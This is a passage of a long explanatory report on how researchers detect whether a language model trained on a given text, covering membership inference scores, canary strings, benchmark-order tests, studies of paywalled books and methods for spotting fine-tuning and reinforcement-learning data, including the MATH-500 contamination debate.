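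The dose was realistic for a single item but not in other ways. The rate comes from simple programming exercises, whereas MuSR has no natural duplicates in Olmo 3's data. Because the researchers duplicated 125 mysteries at once, murder mysteries made up 5% of the training set. Ten passes is also a lot, since Ettinger and colleagues used two for Olmo 3's own fine-tuning. After five passes, the Qwen models had improved on the other mysteries, but Olmo 3 had not. Part of Olmo 3's later lead over the clean model came from a fall in the clean model's score.

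Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that some of the reported progress on benchmarks is shallow, but they do not conclude that it is illusory. The evidence supports the somewhat narrower claim that a modest number of reworded test items can raise scores on a whole benchmark and that the usual filters would not remove those items.

### What a match or its absence proves

A search that finds nothing rules out only the kinds of match it could detect in the data it covered. If a proof occurs once in the pre-training data, a 1% sample has a 99% chance of missing it. Even with 100 scattered copies, the chance of missing them all is about 37%. A full search for exact wording would find every verbatim copy but could miss the same theorem in different notation. Reinforcement-learning data may contain only the question and a number, without the proof.

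A looser definition of a match finds more matches, but each is weaker evidence that the model had seen the answer. In 63% of the CodeForces duplicates, the two texts posed different problems that the same algorithm solves. One MBPP exercise asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a string. The study counts it as a duplicate of a well-known exercise about finding the largest sum of neighbouring numbers in a list. The same method solves both once each 0 is replaced by +1 and each 1 by −1, but thinking of that replacement is arguably the hard part. Mathematicians also prove new theorems by noticing that an old method applies, and this isn't considered copying. For a disputed discovery, investigators would have to decide beforehand how close an earlier text must be to count as a match.

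Finding a match in the training data does not show that the model used the matching text. OLMo 2 correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME competition, and OLMoTrace found one line of the solution word for word in the post-training data. The line is a calculation showing that there are 210 ways to choose four things from ten, which could appear in the solutions to many problems. Liu and colleagues warn that OLMoTrace's matches are not evidence that a document caused the model's answer.

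Training on a complete test set may have no effect on a model's score. Ettinger and colleagues compared two mid-training runs, one on filtered data and one on data that still contained the test items. Filtering lowered the scores on several benchmarks, including DROP, a test of reading comprehension. But the model trained on filtered data did better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, even though all of GSM8K had leaked into the unfiltered data. The developers of Marin, another open model, had seen the same thing and thought it happened because the leaked problems were formatted differently from those in the test.

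Comparisons like this are the most direct way to find out whether a text mattered, but each of these runs used 100 billion tokens and tested the removal of many thousands of items. To test a single proof, researchers would have to retrain the model without it, starting from the stage at which it entered the data, and check whether the model could still solve the problem. Influence functions avoid retraining by estimating how much each training example affected an answer, but according to Liu and colleagues they require far too much computation for trillions of tokens.

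## Can an outsider tell from a model's output that it saw a text?

Outsiders cannot search the training data of the leading commercial models, but they can query the models. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) set out the basic task of using access to a model to decide whether a given record was in its training data. Researchers call this membership inference. A text from the training data is a member, and any other text is a non-member.

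The task is a hypothesis test in which the null hypothesis is that the model did not train on the text. The tester computes a score for the text and rejects the null hypothesis if the score passes a threshold.

### Scoring a text

The simplest score is the average log-probability of the text's tokens:

L(x) = (1/N) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

One score for a text is the logarithm of the model's perplexity on it, with the sign reversed. A score closer to zero means the model predicts the text better. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) reports that texts in the training data score higher on average, because developers train the model to predict them well.

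Most tokens in a text are easy to guess whether or not the model has met the text before, and they dilute the average. *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models* (2023) introduced a score called Min-K% Prob, which uses only the tokens that the model found hardest:

Min-K%(x) = (1/|S|) · Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁), summed over the tokens in S

Here S is the K% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. The invented example below uses a ten-word sentence that was absent from one model's training data and appeared many times in the other's. It treats each word as a token.

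| Word | Probability, untrained | Log | Probability, trained | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| lemma | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| fails | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| for | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| graphs | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| with | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| seventeen | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0.30 | −1.20 |
| vertices | 0.80 | −0.22 | 0.80 | −0.22 |
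| and | 0.20 | −1.61 | 0.20 | −1.61 |
| loops | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.25 | −1.39 |

The average log-probability is −2.03 for the untrained model and −1.43 for the trained one. With K = 20, the Min-K% score uses only the two least probable words. The score is −4.26 for the untrained model, from "seventeen" and "loops", and −2.65 for the trained model, from "lemma" and "fails". Training raised the average by 0.6 and the Min-K% score by 1.6.

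Both scores still depend on how predictable the text is. According to *Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024), Min-K% tends to flag a text as training data simply because its words are common. One method meant to correct for this divides the score by the text's size after compression with zlib, since predictable text compresses well. Another subtracts the score that a second model, the reference model, gives the same text.

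### Counting the errors

The true-positive rate is the share of members that a test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. A looser threshold can raise both. Suppose three members score −1.4, −2.0 and −2.6, and three non-members score −1.8, −2.3 and −3.0. If the test flags everything above −1.9, it flags one member and one non-member, so both rates are one in three. Raising the threshold to −1.5 keeps the true-positive rate at one in three and lowers the false-positive rate to zero.

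Researchers often summarise a test's performance across all thresholds in one number, the area under the curve (AUC). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. In the example, the member scores higher in six of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.67. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

A test can have a high AUC and still be useless, because AUC includes performance at thresholds that produce too many false alarms to be acceptable. Someone who accuses a company of training on a particular proof needs a threshold with very few false alarms, and the true-positive rate at that threshold may be tiny.

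### Why the early successes shrank

The 2023 paper tested Min-K% on WikiMIA, a collection of Wikipedia texts, and reported an AUC 7.4% above the best earlier method's. But the WikiMIA texts labeled as training data date from before 2017, and those labeled as unseen date from after 2023. A test can therefore separate the two groups by the events they describe.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, measured how much this matters. They used the Pythia models, whose training data is public, and drew members from the part of a text collection used for training and non-members from the part held back. On most kinds of text, all five methods they tried had an AUC below 0.6. They then replaced the held-back Wikipedia articles with articles written from August 2023 onwards, more than three years after the newest members. The table gives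 the AUC for the largest model, which has 12 billion parameters.

| Score | Non-members from the same period | Non-members from August 2023 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Min-K% | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Difference from a reference model | 0.58 | 0.80 |

The model and the members are the same in both columns, so the gain comes entirely from the choice of non-members. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that on some of these benchmarks, "blind" methods that never query the model do far better than the published attacks, which is an even clearer sign of trouble. It proposes comparing the text a model trained on just before a saved checkpoint with the text it trained on just after. The order of the data is random, so the two sets differ only in whether the model had trained on them by that checkpoint.

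Duan and colleagues suggest two reasons for the weak results on fair comparisons. First, a large model trains on an enormous amount of text, usually going through each document about once, which leaves little trace. Second, documents outside the training data share many phrases with documents in it. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in the held-back Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training data.

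Later methods have improved on this only modestly. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on OLMo 2, using members and non-members matched for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. A classifier given only the words of each text scored 0.50, no better than chance, which suggests the matching worked. The best methods, including the simple zlib correction, reached an average AUC of 0.68. Deliberately mismatching the two groups shifted the AUC of some methods by up to 0.42, more than twice the gap between the best average and chance.

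They also found that curated mathematics data, such as the school problems in GSM8K, was much easier to detect than other kinds of text. This is more encouraging for disputes about mathematics, but those problems are short and uniform in style, and a research proof has little in common with them.

### Training the same model without the text

The weak results could mean that the methods are poor or that training leaves little to find. To separate these explanations, researchers have trained models with and without chosen texts, which is very expensive. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Each trained on a random half of a collection of web pages, so for any page, about half the models had seen it and half had not.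 The tester can then compare two probabilities:

Λ(x) = p(observed score | trained on x) / p(observed score | not trained on x)

If pages like this one usually score −2.1 in models that saw them and −2.3 in models that did not, a score of −2.1 is evidence that the model saw the page. This comparison, called the likelihood ratio attack, adjusts for how predictable each page is. With 128 reference models and ordinary training for a single pass through the data, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters, and the largest model gave 0.553. When a 140-million-parameter model trained on the same data ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth. Few developers, however, repeat most of their data that often.

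The errors were common even where the method was most confident. Of the 1,000 pages with the highest scores, 287 were non-members.

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a closer version of the experiment on a real model. They repeated the official mid-training stage of the smallest OLMo 2 model, which covers 50 billion tokens, and replaced 0.135% of the tokens with documents of their own. The documents came in pairs matched for source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which of the two went in. The Allen Institute's own run served as the twin: it used the same data in the same order apart from the replacements. For a document d, the researchers measured

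τ(d) = L_treated(d) − L_twin(d)

where L is the average log-probability. For 4,832 pairs of papers, encyclopedia pages and forum posts that the model had not met before, one exposure raised this difference by 0.022 more for the inserted document than for its partner. Each token became about 2% more probable. The effect is real, but it is small compared with the variation between documents.

With the twin as reference, the AUC was 0.767. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents. Suppose an investigator initially put the chance that the model had trained on a certain draft at 10%. A flag from the test would multiply the odds by 3.8 and raise the chance to about 30%. If the test didn't flag the draft, the chance would fall only to 9.7%. A refined score with a separate threshold for each kind of document caught 31.4%, and a flag from that test would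 raise the chance to 78%. But no outsider has such a twin for a commercial model, and without any reference the AUC stayed within 0.07 of random guessing.

A paper is much easier to detect when the training data contains several copies of it. When Banaei and colleagues inserted the same paper more than once, the test began to detect most papers somewhere between four and eight copies, still at a 1% false-positive rate. Detection gets harder as training continues, and papers from the first sixth of the stage had lost at least 79% of their peak effect by the end. But 89% of the average effect survived post-training.

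Pooling many documents also helps, as Puerto, Gubri and colleagues had argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (2024). With the twin as reference, 13 matched pairs were enough to detect training on a collection 80% of the time, at a false-positive rate of 5%. The test needed 14 pairs when the reference was a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the published checkpoint from before the stage. A publisher with hundreds of articles could use such a test if a suitable reference model existed, but a mathematician with one unpublished proof would have too few documents.

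In the same experiment, arXiv papers that the researchers had never inserted still gained 0.042 in average log-probability, because the model had trained on other arXiv papers. Inserting a paper added only a further 0.023. A model that has recently trained on a field will therefore predict a new paper in that field better even if it never saw the paper, so a higher log-probability alone doesn't show that it did.

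### Why nobody can state the false-positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, on Your Data, argue that the problem goes deeper than weak methods. To convince a judge, the accuser must show that the test would rarely give this result for a model that had not trained on the text. In symbols, for a text x and a score T that leads to an accusation when it falls in a region R,

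FPR = Pr[ T(f, x) ∈ R ], where f is a model trained on the same data without x

The probability concerns one fixed text and many possible training runs of the model. Estimating it requires retraining the model without the text, probably several times. Outsiders do not know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and could not afford the computation even if they did.

Researchers' usual substitute is to run the test on texts published after the training cutoff and count the false alarms. These texts are newer than the training texts, so dates are again a problem. Choosing texts from just before and just after the cutoff reduces the difference in date, but the test then applies only to texts from that short period. This method also relies on the stated cutoff, which may not hold for the source being tested.

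Another substitute is to compare the probabilities a model assigns to a published text and to the author's unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues use a thought experiment to argue that this can mislead. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and could as easily have chosen Leo Osborne. A model not trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because it would have trained on reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages. The comparison would wrongly indicate that the model had trained on the novels.

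This last objection matters less for a disputed discovery than for a copyright case. If a model was trained on a blog post explaining a proof but not on the paper containing it, a court might find no copying of the paper, but the argument was still in the training data. The central objection still applies in full. Banaei and colleagues could measure their false-positive rate only because the Allen Institute had published its data, code and checkpoints.

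### Random strings and random alternatives

Zhang and colleagues accept tests in which chance decided, before the developer collected the data, what the text would contain. The best-known example is the canary string, a unique random string placed in a document. Suppose a mathematician draws one of the million six-digit codes at random and hides it in a web page with her proof. After the model's release, she has the model score the same line with each of the million codes and ranks the results. If she decides in advance to claim membership only when her code is among the top k of the |X| possibilities, then

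FPR ≤ k / |X|

With k = 100, the false-positive rate is at most 100 in 1,000,000, or 0.01%. If a model has not trained on the page, or on anything influenced by the code, its ranking does not depend on which code she drew. Only 100 codes can be in the top 100 of any ranking, so a randomly drawn code has at most a 0.01% chance of being among them. She does not need to know anything about the training data to establish this bound.

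Any random choice made before publication would work for this test. If an author flips a coin to choose between two equally good wordings in each of ten places, there are 1,024 possible versions. A test that requires the published version to rank first then has a false-positive rate of at most 1 in 1,024. Watermarking is a related method, which Zhang and colleagues also accept. A secret random key determines which words appear slightly more often in a text, and the tester checks whether the model's output has the same pattern.

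The guarantee limits false alarms but not misses. A developer's cleaning program may remove a hidden string, and a single exposure may leave too little trace to detect. Canaries are also useless for a proof already in circulation, because authors have to insert them beforehand. As with a match in searchable data, a positive result does not show that the model relied on the proof.

### Getting the model to recite

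A model that writes out a long passage word for word gives much stronger evidence than a high score. Zhang and colleagues justify this with the same kind of ranking. If a tester tries |P| prompts, and |U| continuations are about equally plausible, then roughly

FPR ≲ |P| / |U|

Suppose a passage is 50 tokens long and each token is one of two equally plausible options. There are then 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible passages, and the chance of producing the right one by luck in 1,000 prompts is about one in a trillion.

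The calculation fails when the text is predictable. A model can continue "1 2 3 4" without having seen the document it comes from. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), models completed sequences that filters had removed from their training data, but the published examples include predictable ones such as a run of calendar dates and a list of American presidents with their terms of office. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a replication with 1,000 memorised sequences and reports that many of the texts its model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate. Mathematical writing is less predictable than boilerplate but more predictable than a novel. Once a proof has defined its terms, a few lines of algebra may have only one sensible continuation, so reproducing them is weak evidence that the model saw the text. Reproducing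 the author's digressions, unusual notation or misprints would be much stronger evidence.

Models sometimes recite long passages. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), researchers recovered thousands of words of the first Harry Potter novel, almost verbatim, from every commercial model they tested, but that book has been widely copied and quoted.

A model's failure to recite a text is weak evidence that the text was absent from its training data. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the pages that their method had correctly identified as training data. Even the easiest page would have required more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. The measured amount of recitation also depends on how it is counted. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the largest Llama 2 model recited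 7.24% of the tested passages from *The Great Gatsby* when it always chose the most likely next token. The figure was 20.91% when the researchers instead calculated each passage's probability directly and counted those with a realistic chance of appearing.

### The order of a test set

Benchmarks allow a test that needs no planted string. The questions in a benchmark are usually in no particular order, so a model that has not trained on the file should have no preference for the published order over any other. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test with a known false-positive rate. The tester joins all the questions into one long text, measures its log-probability, and then does the same for m random shuffles. The p-value is

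p = (1 + number of shuffles that score higher than the published order) / (m + 1)

If 2 of 99 shuffles score higher, p = 3/100 = 0.03. A result this extreme would occur at most 3% of the time if the model had never trained on the file. If no shuffle scores higher, p = 0.01, the smallest value possible with 99 shuffles.

To get smaller p-values without much computation, Oren and colleagues divide the file into blocks of neighbouring questions and shuffle only within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order, and they test whether these differences are positive on average. Suppose five blocks give differences of 2.1, 0.4, 1.5, −0.3 and 1.8. The mean is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 1.01, so the standard error is 1.01/√5 = 0.45 and the t-statistic is 1.1/0.45, or about 2.4. With four degrees of freedom, the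 one-sided p-value is about 0.036. Five blocks are too few for a reliable test, and the researchers used 50.

They tried the method on a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose training data they had deliberately contaminated with benchmarks. The test missed all three benchmarks that appeared once, with p-values from 0.16 to 0.48. For benchmarks that appeared ten times or more, the p-values were below one in ten billion. Detection became reliable at about four copies, much as in the later experiment with repeated papers.

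Oren and colleagues then tested LLaMA 2, Mistral, Pythia and GPT-2 on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The main exception was Mistral on a set of school science questions, with p = 0.001. They warn against reading much into this result, because one small p-value could arise by chance among so many tests. Two small p-values for MMLU, a large set of exam questions, are harder to interpret because the researchers first had to exclude files whose questions seemed to be in a meaningful order.

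The guarantee fails if the original order was meaningful, so it doesn't carry over to a proof. A proof's steps are in logical order, and any competent model would assign a higher probability to that order even if it had never seen the proof. The test will also miss a benchmark that the developer shuffled or paraphrased before training.

### Paywalled books and GPT-4o

In *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) tested commercial models with a method that doesn't require the text's token probabilities. They divided 34 technical books published by O'Reilly Media into 13,962 paragraphs and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write three paraphrases of each. They then asked OpenAI's models to identify the original among the four versions, using all 24 possible orders so that a preference for option A would not affect the results.

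Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. GPT-4o picked the original 78% of the time even for books published after its October 2023 cutoff, presumably because it could tell human writing from a paraphrase. High accuracy on one book therefore does not by itself show that the model saw that book. The researchers averaged the results for each book and checked whether books from before the cutoff scored higher than books from after it.

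For the paywalled parts of the books, the AUC was 0.82 for GPT-4o, 0.56 for the smaller GPT-4o Mini and 0.54 for the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. The GPT-4o figure compares 19 earlier books with 5 later ones. The earlier book scored higher in about 78 of the 95 possible pairs. The 95% confidence interval is 0.60 to 0.96. When the researchers shuffled the labels "before" and "after" 5,000 times, 1.4% of the shuffles produced an AUC at least as high.

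A difference in date could affect this test too, although comparing each paragraph with its own paraphrases should remove most of the effect. To check this, Rosenblat and colleagues moved the cutoff to false earlier dates. The AUC for single paragraphs fell to between 0.53 and 0.58, from 0.635 at the true date. They also found that parts of two of the five later books had been available before the cutoff as early-release drafts. If GPT-4o trained on those drafts, the true contrast is stronger than the reported one. Removing one of the two books raised the overall AUC from 0.79 to 0.86. But the early drafts leave only three books as clean examples of text that the model could not have seen.

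The researchers call their results preliminary. GPT-4o scored lower on the free preview text, at 0.64, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared neighbouring free and paywalled passages. They therefore give it little weight as evidence that OpenAI obtained the books from behind the paywall. They also note that excerpts could have reached the model through quotations or users' questions. One of the three authors, Tim O'Reilly, is the publisher's chief executive, and the O'Reilly Foundation paid for part of the work. The study gives reasonable grounds for suspecting that GPT-4o trained on some of these books, but it cannot identify which ones, and it has no exact false-positive rate, for the reasons that Zhang and colleagues gave.

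### An idea has no fixed wording

Apart from the planted codes, all these tests have the same weakness as n-gram searches. They detect familiar wording, but a person can write the same argument in many ways. Duan and colleagues took texts from the training data and replaced 5% of the tokens with others of similar meaning. A threshold on average log-probability that flagged 10% of texts from outside the training data flagged only 2.5% of the altered arXiv papers and 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia articles. The altered texts looked less like training data than those unseen texts did, probably because the substituted words read slightly oddly.

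The opposite mistake is also possible. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) concludes that a positive score cannot distinguish training on the exact text from training on close variants of it. This limitation would defeat a claim that a model was trained on a particular copyrighted file, but it hardly matters to someone asking whether the model was trained on the proof in any form.

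A model that can solve a problem unaided can also predict each step of the solution fairly well, so its score on the draft will be high whether it remembers the argument or can work it out. Comparing it with a weaker reference model wouldn't correct for this, because the weaker model can't follow the argument. The reference model would have to be equally capable and known not to have trained on the proof. If such a model existed, investigators could ask it to solve the problem instead.

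Most of these scores, like the measurement of effective cutoffs, also need token probabilities that commercial services generally withhold. When Rosenblat and colleagues ran their study, OpenAI supplied probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens of an answer. That is enough to score a multiple-choice question but not a proof, which may contain less likely tokens. If the model learned the result through reinforcement learning, there may be no solution text to score.

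## How is fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning data detected?

Post-training data is harder to investigate than web pages because anyone can look at the web and guess what a crawl would have collected, but outsiders cannot see the problems a company bought from specialists or the example answers it took from another model. The data can also be newer than the model's advertised cutoff. OpenAI kept collecting some data for GPT-6 Astra for months after that date.

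### What reinforcement learning leaves behind

Fine-tuning, like pre-training, makes the example text more probable, and most membership tests rely on this effect. Reinforcement learning instead rewards attempts that the model writes itself. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-training for Large Language Models* that this does not directly train the model to make a published solution more probable.

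Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, measured how detection differs between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. From MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH benchmark, they chose 128 problems that the model Qwen2-7B solved sometimes but not always. They put half of these in a training set of 640 problems and left the other half out. They trained one copy of the model by fine-tuning and another by reinforcement learning, with the same number of passes over the training set. They then tried to tell the two halves apart using the probabilities each copy assigned to the reference solutions.

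| Training | AUC, average log-probability | AUC, Min-K% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuning, one pass | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Fine-tuning, two passes | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Reinforcement learning, one pass | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning, two passes | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the training set from 54.9% to 71.8%. The reference solutions became less probable, perhaps because the model moved towards its own way of writing, but the drop was equal for both halves of the problems. The halves differed only in accuracy, which rose from 14.1% to 17.0% on the practised problems and fell from 13.2% to 8.8% on the others. The final gap of 8.2 points has a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 to 15.9, so even with 64 problems in each half, the effect is only just distinguishable from zero.

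### The Qwen2.5 models and MATH-500

Sometimes an unexpected gain from reinforcement learning turns out to involve data from an earlier training stage. In 2025, many researchers tested new reinforcement-learning methods on Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, and measured progress on MATH-500. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) checked in *Reasoning or Memorization?* whether the models already knew these problems. They gave each model the first 80%, 60% or 40% of a problem's text and let it continue, always taking the most likely next token. They counted how often the model completed the question exactly and how often it went on to give the right answer.

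One problem begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". From these words alone, Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question, which asks how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Nothing in the opening suggests 2²⁴. Llama3.1-8B, a similarly sized Meta model, wrote a different question.

The table gives the share of problems that each model completed exactly from the first 60%.

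| Problem set | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 (30 problems) | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 (30 problems) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math (272 problems) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 (100 problems) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, whose problems came out after the Qwen2.5 models, the figures were 2.0% for Qwen and 1.0% for Llama.

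This is strong evidence that the models had trained on many of the MATH-500 questions. Some endings are easy to guess, and Llama completed 17.8% of the problems when given the first 80% of the text, but guessing cannot explain a 50-point gap when only the first 60% was given. The evidence that the models trained on the solutions is weaker, because a model that has reconstructed a question may then solve it rather than recall the solution. The Minerva problems were public well before Qwen2.5, yet the models could complete hardly any of them, so a benchmark's age alone does not show that it is contaminated.

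Both Qwen models in the table are base models, so the questions must have entered their training data before post-training. Wu and colleagues suspect the questions came from GitHub repositories that contain benchmark problems with their official solutions. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), the developers acknowledge in their Qwen2.5-Math report that contamination is possible because the training and validation parts of MATH are very similar.

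### Gains from random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, had used reinforcement learning to train the same model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and tested it on the same benchmark, MATH-500. Correct rewards raised its score by 29.1 percentage points, and random rewards raised it by 21.4. Almost three quarters of the gain therefore did not require information about which answers were right. Random rewards often failed to improve the scores of Llama 3 and OLMo 2.

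Both groups attribute learning from random rewards to clipping, a safeguard that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Within the limits, random rewards push the probability up and down equally often, so the pushes cancel out on average. Outside them, clipping removes the pushes that would move the probability further away. If the limits are 0.8 and 1.2 times the old probability, a token at 0.5 has a range of 0.4 to 0.6 and gets pulled back from either side. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the upward correction ever applies. Random rewards can therefore make a model's very likely outputs even more likely.

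The two groups disagree about what that was. Shao and colleagues emphasise code reasoning, their term for working through a problem by writing a program without running it. The share of answers with such code rose from 65% to over 90% during training with spurious rewards. Wu and colleagues think the model was recalling answers. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on randomly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have seen before. Correct rewards steadily improved the results, random rewards gave at best small and unstable gains, and rewards for wrong answers made performance collapse.

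Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination explains the random-reward gains, but their experiment doesn't quite establish this because it also changed the type of problem and the reward. The uncontaminated problems were long calculations with decimals rather than competition problems, and a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. The researchers replaced the right-or-wrong reward with a graded one because the model almost never got every decimal right.

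Part of the gain may come from how the models were measured. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official and standardised evaluations, and argue that the papers reported starting scores that were too low. Wu and colleagues found that a likely reason is the chat template, the fixed markers that show where a user's message begins and ends. Adding it sharply lowered the base models' scores, and much of the apparent improvement only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to its score without the template.

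Later work has not settled the matter. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards also helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, even though the model almost never reasons in code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training in which random tokens replaced the questions. The results depended sharply on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the tokens. Since there was no real problem to remember, the training must have strengthened some general way of responding. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and notes that the random-reward gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. It calls the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

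There is much stronger evidence that MATH-500 is contaminated than that the contamination explains the random-reward gains. Either way, a higher score after reinforcement learning doesn't show that the model learned to reason better in that stage, or that the test problems were in the reinforcement-learning data. The training may have brought out an answer, habit or skill the base model already had.

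### Narrowed answers as a sign of practice

Researchers look for traces of reinforcement learning in a model's answers, because a model that has often been rewarded for one route to an answer tends to keep taking it. Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) tracked this tendency during training in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers.) The researchers sampled many answers to each problem and grouped them by their reasoning. After training, 45% of the problems used in training had at most two groups of answers, compared with 22% of the other problems. Answers to both kinds of problem had become more uniform, so uniformity alone does not show that a model was trained on a problem.

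Their test, Min-kNN Distance, needs only the text of the answers:

1. Ask the model the same question 32 times.
2. For each pair of answers, count the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other, and divide by the length of the longer.
3. For each answer, keep the distance to its nearest neighbour.
4. Average the ten smallest of these distances.

In an invented example with four answers per problem, the nearest-neighbour distances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the first problem and 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 for the second. The two smallest distances average 0.1 for the first problem and 0.4 for the second, so the first is more likely to have been in the training data.

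The method of Tao and colleagues, called Self-Critique, instead asks the model to change its mind. The tester first takes the model's most likely answer and records the entropy at each token:

Hₜ = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

where the sum runs over every token v that could come next. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and grows as more options become plausible. The tester then shows the model its own answer, asks for a different solution, and records the entropies again. The score compares the two sequences, E₁ and E₂:

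Score = cos(E₁, E₂) × (length of the shorter / length of the longer)

with zeros added to the shorter sequence so that the cosine can be computed. A high score means that the model was certain and uncertain in the same places both times, which suggests that it could not leave its first route.

Suppose the tokens in the first answer have entropies 0.1, 1.0, 0.2 and 0.8. If the tokens in the second answer have entropies 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the score is 0.99. If the second answer instead has five tokens with entropies 0.9, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.6, the cosine is 0.29 and the length factor is 4/5, so the score is 0.23.

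To test Self-Critique, Tao and colleagues trained two models by reinforcement learning on half of the problems in AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 and on two kinds of computer-generated logic puzzle. Self-Critique had an average AUC of 0.70 for one model and 0.64 for the other, compared with 0.59 and 0.54 for the best existing method. The AIME results are imprecise because each set has only 30 problems. With 15 problems used in training and 15 left out, an AUC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.09.

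When Zhang and colleagues later trained the same two models on the same kinds of puzzle, Self-Critique did much worse:

| Model and puzzle | Self-Critique, Tao and colleagues | Self-Critique, Zhang and colleagues | Min-kNN Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Knights and Knaves | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SAT | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B, Knights and Knaves | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
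| DeepSeek-Math-7B, SAT | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

Self-Critique averaged 0.51 and Min-kNN Distance averaged 0.70 across eight models. The training runs were separate, which may explain some of the disagreement, but a test that depends so much on the details of a run is a poor basis for an accusation.

The evidence for Min-kNN Distance has a weakness too. For the four publicly released models in the study, the practised problems came from the models' training sets and the unpractised ones from AIME and other benchmarks. If the benchmark problems were harder, the models' answers to them would have varied more even if practice had no effect. The AUC fell only from 0.72 to 0.71 when the researchers reworded the training problems, but this doesn't rule out a difference in difficulty, because rewording a problem doesn't make it harder. The puzzle results in the table are less open to this objection.

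Both detectors work better on problems that show little sign of having been in the pre-training data, so they suit a recent proof better than an old benchmark. The bigger difficulty with a research problem is finding a fair comparison. A model may give 32 similar answers because the problem was in its fine-tuning or reinforcement-learning data, or because the problem has only one natural solution. The investigator would need other problems of the same kind and difficulty to tell which.

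Someone who has the model's weights can also test for training data with reinforcement learning. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) proposes rewarding a copy of the model for reproducing a candidate text, on the theory that reinforcement learning mostly brings out what the weights already contain. Dai and colleagues tried this on models that had been fine-tuned on known solutions. The reinforcement learning made all the reference solutions less probable, but the average log-probability fell by about 0.2 less for solutions used in the fine-tuning. The method needs a candidate text, so it cannot detect an answer the model learned without one.

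### Later training can hide earlier contamination

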